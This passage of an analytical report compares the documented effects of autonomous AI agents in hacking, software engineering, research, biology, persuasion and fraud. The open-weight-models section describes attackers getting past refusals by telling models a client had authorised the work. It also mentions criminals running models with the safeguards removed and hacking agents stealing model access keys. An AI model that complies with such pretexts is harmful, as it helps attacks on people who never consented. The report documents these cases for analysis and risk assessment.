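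The known data thefts are larger than anything the accidental break-ins caused. In addition to the thefts affecting 67,000 South Koreans and the teachers' union, agents breached 25 companies and at least 600,000 credit card records were stolen, according to Gambit Security, an Israeli company cited by Reuters. These thefts directly affected people who never agreed to take part. The attackers intended them, and in most cases agents carried out much of the attack themselves.

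There is no comparable evidence of a large-scale consequence. Few of the cases include an estimate of financial losses. One exception is the theft of AI access, in which attackers break into a company's cloud account and run models at its expense. Google's incident responders saw fraudulent charges of over $100,000 in a day and up to $1 million in total. Reaching $20 billion, the threshold for catastrophic economic impact in the survey of 272 experts, would take 20,000 losses of $1 million. Attackers can also steal AI access without using an agent, so these losses can't automatically be attributed to autonomous AI.

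Defenders may be spending more than attackers have cost them. PYMNTS's *Hackers Use AI Agents to Do Hacking for Them* (2026) reports that Bank of America assigned 1,000 contractors and 3,000 employees to repair flaws that Claude Mythos and other models found. If all 4,000 worked on this full-time at $60 an hour, one month would cost about $38 million. This spending is mainly preventive, and no count of losses from attacks would include it.

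Break-ins have so far risen faster than documented damage. This may be because attackers still struggle to turn access into money. The damage may also take longer to appear. Thieves can sell stolen data months later, and a foreign ministry can't easily put a monetary value on the harm done when intruders read its mail.

### Which attacks investigators see

Most of these figures come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. According to The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, CrowdStrike responded to the Vapor Panda campaign by advising organizations, among other things, to install security software of the kind it sells. This conflict of interest matters more for the totals than for the individual cases, because a company has some freedom in deciding what counts as an attack by an agent.

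Victims and officials have confirmed parts of several cases. South Korean banks reported their own breaches, and two smaller businesses on the e-commerce hacker's list told Reuters that the hacker had compromised them. Greece's cybersecurity chief confirmed that a known Chinese group had attacked the foreign ministry. Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* links that attack to Vapor Panda, but the newspaper inferred this, because CrowdStrike did not name the Greek body.

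Careless attackers are much easier to study than careful ones. NorForge could watch hackers because they had left their control panels unprotected, and Google found the exploit-writing system on an exposed server. Cisco Talos, another security research group, has studied how attackers work using logs left behind by coding tools such as Claude Code.

Investigators may wrongly conclude that agents mostly serve amateurs if careless attackers are easier to find than careful ones. For example, if they find 80 of 100 careless attackers but only 5 of 100 careful ones, 94% of the attackers they see will be careless. Google's analysts found that current agent tools "trade stealth for velocity", but this may be partly because stealthier tools are harder to find.

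The same bias could inflate the share of attacks that appear to have run without supervision. Someone who forgets to put a password on a control panel may also be quick to leave an agent unsupervised, while a skilled spy may approve every step and never appear in the data. The recorded number of attacks is probably too low because it misses such spies.

Investigators who rely on an attacker's records also repeat any mistakes the agent made in them. Amazon's decoy systems captured ARTEX agents at work in October and November, but Amazon could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*.

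Future attacks may leave less evidence for investigators. SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026) reports that much of the criminal AI software tracked by the intelligence company Flashpoint has disappeared from public view, and that criminals run their own models with the safeguards removed. Anthropic could describe GTG-1002 in detail because it had records of the group using its product. Developers have no such records when attackers run a model on their own computers.

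### How open-weight models spread the ability

The suspected spies who used Cairn ran 13 of their 25 operations on GLM-5.2 and the other 12 on two DeepSeek models. They told the models that a client had authorised the work, and none of the models refused. The FBI found that attackers who use ARTEX choose DeepSeek's Flash models most often. These models are fairly capable and cheap, and they show no obvious safeguards when the user describes the task as penetration testing.

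The price of model access matters because agents process so much text. Google's analysts found sellers on underground markets offering access for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens. At those prices, the 1.4 billion tokens that Vapor Panda's planning agents read in a single intrusion would cost between $140 and $35,000. A group with its own hardware can avoid these charges by running an open-weight model.

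AISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with earlier Claude models gives an idea of how far open-weight models lag. Going by release dates, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on single hacking tasks and seven months on whole attacks. The suspected spies were using it against real organisations by September at the latest.

AISI estimates that the length of tasks the best models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind can handle tasks about 55% as long as the best models can, and one seven months behind about 36% as long. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, so with the same lag an open-weight equivalent would appear between January and April 2027. That fits the 2027 forecast by Peter Haigh of the NCSC, but the lag was measured on one model and could easily change.

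The lag made little difference in many of the attacks so far, because the agents only had to exploit old flaws and guess weak passwords. In 2026, the security company Forescout tested 50 commercial, open-source and underground models. All of them could complete basic vulnerability research and half could produce working exploits on their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*. A year earlier, 55% of models failed at basic vulnerability research and 93% failed to develop an exploit. The open-source DeepSeek 3.2 could handle the basic tasks, and all the test tasks together cost less than $0.70.

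Attackers can also use closed models. The e-commerce hacker apparently combined DeepSeek with Claude Code, and Gambit Security found that Russian-speaking extortionists had used the coding tool Cursor to break into seven organisations. Developers can ban such users once they notice them, but bans work less well against people with stolen accounts. In the largest campaign that Amazon's decoys recorded, agents searched for login keys to commercial AI models, and the stolen keys gave them model access for the next search, as The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* explains.

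Withdrawing the software has not worked well either. ARTEX's author took it offline on 8 October because of the abuse, nine days before Vapor Panda began its campaign with it. Copies and a commercial version continued to circulate, and by early November researchers could find more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the open internet, though some may not have belonged to criminals. Developers of open-weight models face the same problem because they cannot recall copies that users have already downloaded.

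## What has happened in other domains

By November 2026, attackers had used AI agents to break into well over a hundred organisations. But agents had probably already had comparable effects in software engineering, in which case hacking was not the first domain. AI developers took precautions over biology before they did so over hacking, and fraud victims reported large losses involving AI, but in both fields AI mostly helped people who did the rest of the work themselves.

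### Code that agents write for paying customers

Companies that sell coding tools often report how much of their own code AI writes. In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80% of its merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

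These percentages are a poor guide to autonomy. An engineer who accepts suggestions line by line and one who delegates a whole feature may both end up with software that AI mostly wrote. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) separates three kinds of tool. Autocomplete, which became widely available in 2022, suggests code as a person types. "Sync" agents write and edit code alongside the developer, while "async" agents take an assignment and work on it unsupervised. Autocomplete only performs single steps, so early figures like Google's are weak evidence about agents.

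*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that makes customer-support software for other businesses. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told engineers to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for review before adding it to the shared code. Active developers averaged 21.2 merged pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 109% increase.

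AI probably caused less than half of that increase. To separate its effect from other changes, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with the output of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is an increase of 46% at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. Two other methods, which compare AI users only with developers who had not yet started using it, give about 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think those methods understate a benefit that grows with practice. Developers also chose when to start, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

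By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, and the share reviewed by a second person had fallen from 89% to 68%. At least 22% of requests must therefore have been AI-authored and not reviewed by a second person, even if all the requests not labelled as AI-authored also went unreviewed. Developers merged about 85% of all requests, so some of that unreviewed AI code must have gone into the product. An AI reviewer checked most requests, and the developer who submitted the code may have read it. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

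This meets the definition of a direct consequence, because agents changed a product that other businesses used. The company's records of Claude Code, an agent, begin in July 2025, two months before Anthropic detected the campaign against about 30 organisations. Agents therefore probably affected paying customers before any known spy or criminal used them to carry out most of an attack. The order is less clear if defensive work counts, since Google's Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite in late 2024. Nobody can date the first useful change by a coding agent, because companies announce break-ins and security fixes but seldom routine product improvements.

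People chose the 30 organisations to be hacked, just as people told the coding agents what to build, so autonomy is not enough to make hacking the first domain. Hacking is more plausibly the first domain where people used agents to harm outsiders who, unlike the software company, had never agreed to deal with an agent.

Coding agents also spread well beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. It detected no AI-written pull requests in the first quarter of 2024, but found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period. The true share may be higher, because developers can use AI without leaving a trace.

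### More code, but not much more software

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI coding tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The cumulative effect of all three kinds of tool shrinks as the code gets closer to reaching users.

| Measure of output | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
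|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The 30% rise in releases came from tools that worked with a person present, so even that figure is not evidence about the most autonomous tools. The researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for async agents, because those agents cannot release software directly (Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). Autocomplete raised releases by 10% and sync agents by 20%, which compound to about 32%.

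The study's explanation is that code still has to pass through people who review it, combine it with other work and decide when to release it. How far extra code can make up for scarce human effort depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if one cannot replace the other at all. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25. Suppose a stage of production depends equally on the code that arrives, *A*, and on human effort, *H*, both of which start at 1. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

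output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and increasing it without limit raises output by only 26%. Adding another such stage would reduce that 26% to about 10%. The equal weights are only illustrative, but any positive weight on human effort caps the gain.

The growth in software also hasn't led people to use more of it. Demirer and colleagues studied four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found a broad rise in new apps since mid-2025. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps failed to reach a modest audience. The apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

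Autonomous AI therefore has no demonstrated large-scale consequence in software engineering either. The marketplace data leave out software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, where the benefit could be larger. But both programmers and hackers now finish the digital part of their work faster than they can turn it into something valuable. The hacker who broke into over 100 companies still had to find data worth stealing, and a developer with ten new apps still has to find users.

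### Research is harder when nothing checks the answer

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and the company found no sustained doubling of its pace. Even if Claude completed its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). To double the pace this way, Claude would have to instantly complete the work that now takes up half of the total time.

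Leading work under supervision is also different from answering an open-ended research question alone. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could answer such questions, using two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 for the model, and computing power for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed what the agent wrote.

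The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, but dismissed them after tests on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent.

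The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two failures are also statistically compatible with a success rate of up to 78%, since an agent that good would still fail twice in a row about 5% of the time. The records of the runs are more informative than the number of failures, because both agents made the same kinds of mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol made them too when it repeated one of the tasks with different software. However, GPT-5.6 Sol also failed every run on Zero Energy, and its successor solved it, so the agents' weakness at research may not last.

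A hacking agent can find out at once whether a password works, but no program could detect that the research agents' experiment was too small to publish. Mathematics falls between these cases because a computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but mathematicians still have to judge whether the theorem matters and whether someone had already proved it. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many included proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Journals had not reviewed the manuscripts, and OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

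Biological discoveries raise the same problem of originality. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* describes how 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database. Anthropic says scientists gave the agents only high-level direction. The agents picked out 3,500 enzymes of interest, and one noticed an unusual repeating pattern beside one enzyme's gene. Anthropic suspected it had found a new gene-editing mechanism, but its researchers had not established what the sequences do, and no journal had reviewed the work. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had used Claude extensively for his doctorate in Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described essentially the same finding.

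The agents worked almost 20,000 hours in total, about ten years of full-time work for one person. Anthropic says an experienced scientist would need weeks to months for this kind of analysis, so adding up the agents' hours greatly exaggerates the labour they save. Shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement. If the announcement caused the fall, investors lost money because of a discovery that nobody had yet shown to be useful.

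These findings could become important direct consequences of autonomous AI, but they appeared roughly a year after the first publicly known attacks in which agents did most of the work. An agent may also have improved a model that later broke into a bank, but people would count the break-in as hacking.

### Biology brought precautions before a null result

Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions against biological weapons in 2025. Test scores contributed to these decisions. On 322 questions about laboratory problems in virology, leading experts averaged 22%, novices using AI scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. The novices may have scored lower than the latest models because they used older ones, but they may also have used the models poorly.

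*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested whether people could do laboratory work, which a written test doesn't show. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

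| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. Only nine people completed the core sequence, so the trial is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the individual steps, but participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

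RAND's trial of chatbots in hacking also found no significant uplift in completing whole attacks. Soon afterwards, its researchers had an agent solve all the same challenges in under an hour each. Biologists can't update a result so easily, because a new model can type commands in place of a novice hacker but can't do a novice's laboratory work without robots and people to supply them. The biology trial also took 39 four-hour sessions because cells need time to grow, and a better model doesn't shorten that time.

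Bad advice may still explain part of the null result, and newer models could avoid giving it. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalysed the notebooks and chat records of the trial's AI group in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. In one task, participants had to choose suitable pieces of DNA and a method of joining them before starting lab work. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, 12 of whom succeeded. But many had requested several pieces and later used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right pieces and a suitable method, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41% (12 ÷ 29), rather than 21% (12 ÷ 56).

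If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, which is a reason to repeat the trial, but they did not give those models to new participants.

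No laboratory trial of this kind with 2026 models appears to have been published by November 2026. The closest is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which the AI developer Reflection tested whether a novice could plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus better with its model Beam than with another model, Kimi K3. Nobody carried out the plans. The sample was small, with one major outlier, and the result was not statistically significant. Reflection concludes that neither model offers material uplift, but the trial was too small to support such a firm conclusion. Comparing two models also can't show how much either adds to an internet search. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

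On biology tasks that need only a computer, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI outperformed those with only the internet, and sometimes experts too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, and suggests that AI may help novices much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The structural case for hacking would lead us to expect this, since hacking has no physical stage.

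Robots could weaken that barrier. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading models matched or exceeded experts on tasks that combine biology and programming, and one small OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions that made a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes a collaboration in which GPT-5 autonomously designed and ran 36,000 experiments at Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that rents out automated laboratories. This was a beneficial use of AI with a high degree of autonomy in the physical world. But NTI, which works to reduce biological and nuclear threats, finds that laboratory automation has not yet brought the transformation some people expected.

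AI has not played a decisive part in any known biological attack. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra notes that an attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Nobody can ethically test that whole sequence, so researchers test parts of it and guess how they fit together. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends new trials every six months, but cautions that nobody knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

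Governments are spending money before they have that answer. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will also look for medicines and vaccines, so only part of this spending is a precaution.

### AI that persuades people on its own

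A chatbot can hold a whole conversation without anyone approving its replies, so persuasion needs less human labour than laboratory work. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first two, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The table gives AI's lead over each group of human persuaders, in points on that scale.

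| Human persuaders | AI's lead |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters, against AI limited to human speed and length | 0.0 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the researchers offered them prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took around 95 seconds, while AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues made AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it lost its advantage, though a campaign using AI would have no reason to impose those limits. AI may have won by supplying more information faster rather than by understanding people better.

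In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children. The donors were study participants, but the charity received actual money, so this is a small direct consequence. The researchers chose the cause and wrote the instructions, and AI then ran the conversations, so it had roughly as much autonomy as an AI that carries out a whole cyberattack under human direction.

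The participants, however, were paid and had agreed to talk to a stranger, whereas a voter at home can leave the chat. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way conversations, but those reports don't establish how many people these conversations persuaded.

### Fraud has the largest reported losses

Unlike voters, fraud victims usually know what they lost. In 2025 the FBI's complaint centre, IC3, counted losses involving AI for the first time, with 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). That is about 4.3% of the $20.877 billion in total losses (SecureWorld, *FBI*, 2026).

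The average loss per complaint involving AI was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. This does not show that AI doubles what a scammer can steal, because AI complaints are weighted toward investment scams, which may be expensive with or without AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes $632 million of the AI losses, about 71%, to investment scams, compared with only about 41% of losses overall.

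For comparison, IC3 lists 2025 losses of $435 million from data breaches and $1.3 billion from breaches of personal data. Hacking agents would have had to cause about half of those losses to match the fraud figure, and there is no sign that they did. Most known campaigns that used them came in 2026. Judging by reported losses alone, AI's effects on fraud were therefore probably larger than those of hacking agents, and they came earlier.

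But the fraud figures mostly cover scams in which AI assisted a person. KTVU's examples are cloned voices and fake social media profiles, identity documents, and videos of public figures or relatives. A criminal makes these with AI but usually chooses the victim and collects the money himself, so the AI's role counts as advice or single steps on the scale of autonomy. The FBI did not record how many victims dealt with AI that ran the scam alone. AI can out-argue champion debaters, so it can probably also carry on the conversations a scam requires, and some criminals may already use it that way.

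The $893 million could be too low, because many victims never report a scam or don't realise that it involved AI. It could also overstate AI's effect, because some victims would have lost the same money to a scammer who didn't use AI. If half the losses would have happened anyway, AI added about $447 million. Either figure is far below the expert survey's $20 billion threshold for catastrophic economic impact, although the FBI counts only losses reported to it, not all losses worldwide.

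### When developers raised their danger levels

Developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promise stronger safeguards when a model may have reached them. Anthropic calls one such set of safeguards ASL-3. OpenAI calls a capability High if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous and Critical if it could create new ones.

| Date | Developer | Decision |
|---|---|---|
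| May 2025 | Anthropic | Applied ASL-3 safeguards over biological and chemical weapons |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Treated a model as High in biology |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Treated a model as High in cyber |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Treated a model as Critical in cyber |

Biology was the first domain in which AI companies took precautions, about nine months before cyber. The companies acted because they could not rule out a danger, so their decisions don't show how much harm a model does. How much doubt they accept depends on how severe the harm could be. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills a million people has the same expected death toll as an attack certain to kill a thousand. A developer can therefore reasonably act on weaker evidence in biology than in hacking.

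The precautions in biology and cyber also address different degrees of autonomy. In biology, the companies feared that a model would advise a novice, who would then do the work. In cyber, OpenAI's definition of High capability includes automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the flaws it could find and exploit. If we count only precautions against what AI could do by itself, cyber has a stronger claim than biology to the first major one.

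Ranking the domains by evidence of actual harm gives a different order from ranking them by precautions. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that criminals and state-linked attackers were actively using general-purpose AI in cyber operations. They described AI-enabled manipulation as documented but not widespread, and scams as well documented but poorly counted. For biological weapons they relied mainly on what models could do in tests. The accidental break-ins of that summer and the ARTEX and Cairn campaigns came after their report and made the evidence of harm in cyber much stronger.

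The table compares the domains using evidence available by November 2026. The last column gives the highest degree of autonomy in any case that affected outsiders. If a domain has no such case, the column gives the highest degree in the main evidence.

| Domain | Precautionary consequence | Direct consequence | Large-scale consequence | Degree of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | No major one specific to coding | Agents' code in commercial products by 2025 | Not shown: more releases, but no more use of new apps | Whole task under human direction |
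| AI research and mathematics | No danger level known to have been declared reached | Published results in 2026, with their value or originality still unsettled | Not shown | Whole task under human direction |
| Biology | May 2025, over advice to novices | Automated experiments, no known attack | Not shown | Whole series of experiments under human direction, but only advice in the weapons trials |
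| Persuasion | No major one comparable to biology or cyber | Donations raised in an experiment, some reported political use | Not measured | Whole conversation under human direction |
| Fraud | No major one comparable to biology or cyber | Thousands of victims in 2025 | $893 million reported in the US, with AI's own contribution unknown | Mostly advice and single steps |
| Cyber | February 2026, over automated attacks | SQLite flaw found in late 2024, about 30 organisations attacked in 2025, accidental and criminal break-ins in 2026 | Not shown | Nobody involved, in the accidental break-ins |

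## Whether progress in hacking predicts progress elsewhere

Even if hacking was not the first domain where AI agents had real effects, results from it might help people forecast the others. Someone who uses hacking this way could be making any of three claims:

1. Scores in different domains rise together. To check this, researchers need the same models' results on separate tests in each domain.
2. Skill learned in one domain transfers to another. To check this, a developer has to give a model extra training in one domain only and see whether it improves in the other.
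3. Consequences in one domain are followed by consequences in others. To check this, researchers need dated records of real effects, and evidence that the conditions behind them also exist in the other domains.

Two skills can improve together without one improving the other, and without either being put to professional use. For example, a child usually gets better at both arithmetic and French between the ages of 6 and 16, but that doesn't mean arithmetic lessons teach French or that the child will find work as a translator.

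### Similar growth, different levels

In May 2026 AISI compared its hacking results with METR's data on software tasks. The length of software tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to AISI's 4.7 months for hacking. The difference may not be real, since leaving out a single model can lower AISI's figure to 4.1 months.

Progress in software sped up, as it did in hacking. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a software doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025 as a whole. Reasoning models may explain both speedups.

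But the two estimates are not independent. AISI uses METR's method, and METR's trend already includes some hacking. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks behind that trend include cybersecurity as well as software engineering and machine learning.

As in the hacking studies, the growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which might also change the doubling time.

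METR compared a wider range of fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), using nine existing benchmarks and separate data on Tesla's self-driving software.

| Field | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a desktop or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
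| Self-driving | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful horizon, because longer videos were hardly harder | – |

Two fields can improve at the same rate, and so appear as parallel lines on a logarithmic chart, even if agents can work for an hour in one and only a minute in the other. A time horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind. At four months per doubling, that is a lag of 21 to 27 months, which fits METR's estimate of about two years.

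A narrow weakness can cause such a gap. In OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, 75% of the failures examined came from inaccurate mouse clicks. An agent may choose the right action and still miss the button. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* notes that people completed about 73% of OSWorld's tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds, at a time when the best AI systems completed a little over 40%. A hacking agent avoids much of this difficulty because it can type commands instead of clicking.

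Growth rates can also differ between fields. At the rates AISI and METR measured, the time horizon for hacking would grow about 200-fold in three years, while the one for self-driving would grow only 3.5-fold. METR found no field where progress was clearly slower than exponential, but it warns that benchmarks tend to cover tasks that are easy to score and therefore easy to train for. Its comparison left out most of the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

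In AISI's comparison, AI improved at hacking and software over the same period. To give an early warning, hacking would have to improve before other fields, and these results don't show that it does.

### One ability or many

If a single general ability underlies most test scores, a jump in hacking should usually come with jumps elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such an ability with principal component analysis, which combines benchmark scores into weighted sums, the first of which accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible.

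The first sum explained about half the variation and gave positive weights to tests of science, programming, mathematics and other skills, so most models that do well on one of these tests also do well on the others. But it left the other half unexplained, and none of the benchmarks with most of the weight tested hacking. Many scores were also missing, and the analysis filled them in from similar models, which may have made the results look more uniform than they are.

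In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories and 0.79 for those in the same category. Epoch AI's description of its method swaps these two figures, but the difference is modest either way.

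Release dates inflate the correlations between hacking scores and scores in other fields. A model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test, so scores on two tests can correlate even if the tests have little else in common. To find out whether hacking skill helps predict other skills once release date is accounted for, researchers would have to compare models released at about the same time and see whether the better hackers were also better at, say, chemistry.

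Epoch AI calls the second pattern in its data "Claudiness", because Anthropic's models scored highest on it. Those models did well on agentic tasks but less well on vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI thinks this profile results from Anthropic's priorities. If so, training for one kind of work doesn't automatically bring every other skill up to the same level.

Researchers disagree about how many distinct abilities AI models have. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one 2023 study that found a single general factor and another that found three. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* divides Epoch AI's single scale into four skills, partly because some tests that people find trivial are hard for models.

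Epoch AI offers two explanations for why benchmark scores in different fields rise together. One deep ability may improve performance in every field, or developers may be investing in many separate abilities at the same time. Benchmark scores look much the same in both cases, but only a deep ability would bring progress in fields that no developer is working on. If the abilities are separate, a jump in hacking predicts progress in medicine only if developers are also investing in medicine.

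### Where Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from

Anthropic attributes Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This is plausible because an agent exploiting an unfamiliar program has to read its code, guess where it might fail, write a test and keep going after many failures. A programmer needs most of the same skills to fix a difficult bug.

Anthropic's explanation alone does not establish that general skill transfers to hacking. Code used in training contains descriptions of flaws and their fixes, so better coding training may include a good deal of security training. A stronger test would train two copies of a model, one with security material and one without, and compare them on private hacking tasks. If both did almost equally well, general skill would be the better explanation.

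Mythos Preview may have improved more in hacking than in software, though the evidence is weak. It substantially exceeded AISI's hacking trend, but AISI reports that adding it to METR's software data shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 to 4 months. METR's tasks may have been too short to show the full improvement in software.

Coding models provide some indirect evidence that skills transfer between coding and hacking. OpenAI's Codex series specialises in programming, yet GPT-5.3 Codex had about the same hacking horizon in Lyptus's study as Claude Opus 4.6, a general model. But OpenAI may also have trained Codex on security tasks, so this comparison can't show whether its hacking ability came from transfer or from direct training.

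Training on hacking may not improve a model's other skills, even if training on other skills improves its hacking. If better coding and reasoning help with both hacking and data analysis, then progress in hacking is a sign of wider progress but not its cause. A model trained only to attack networks might get little better at writing essays. Researchers could test this by giving a general model extra training on security tasks alone, then measuring whether it improves at programming, biology and persuasion. If it improved at programming but not at persuasion, that would suggest that security training helps only with similar work.

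McFadyen and colleagues found that progress was uneven even among fields that depend on expert knowledge. Newer models could solve many more capture-the-flag tasks and problems from FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics questions, but not many more tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which uses real software repairs, or HealthBench, which covers medicine. The hacking results came from a different set of models, and a score can stay flat because of the test or its grading rather than the models' ability. Still, on these tests, it would have been wrong to predict that software repair would improve as fast as hacking.

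General progress is more striking in robotics. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of whether its models could make a four-legged robot perform a set of tasks. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do any of the tasks alone, and people working with it needed 181 minutes. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 completed all but one in 9 minutes 35 seconds without human help. It failed to return a ball to its starting point, which people had also found hard.

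Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributes the improvement to scaling up general-purpose models. Controlling a robot depends partly on writing code, so better coding could have helped, but there is no sign that hacking skill helped. The robot also had only a few tasks to do, and success at them falls far short of reliable work in a factory or a home.

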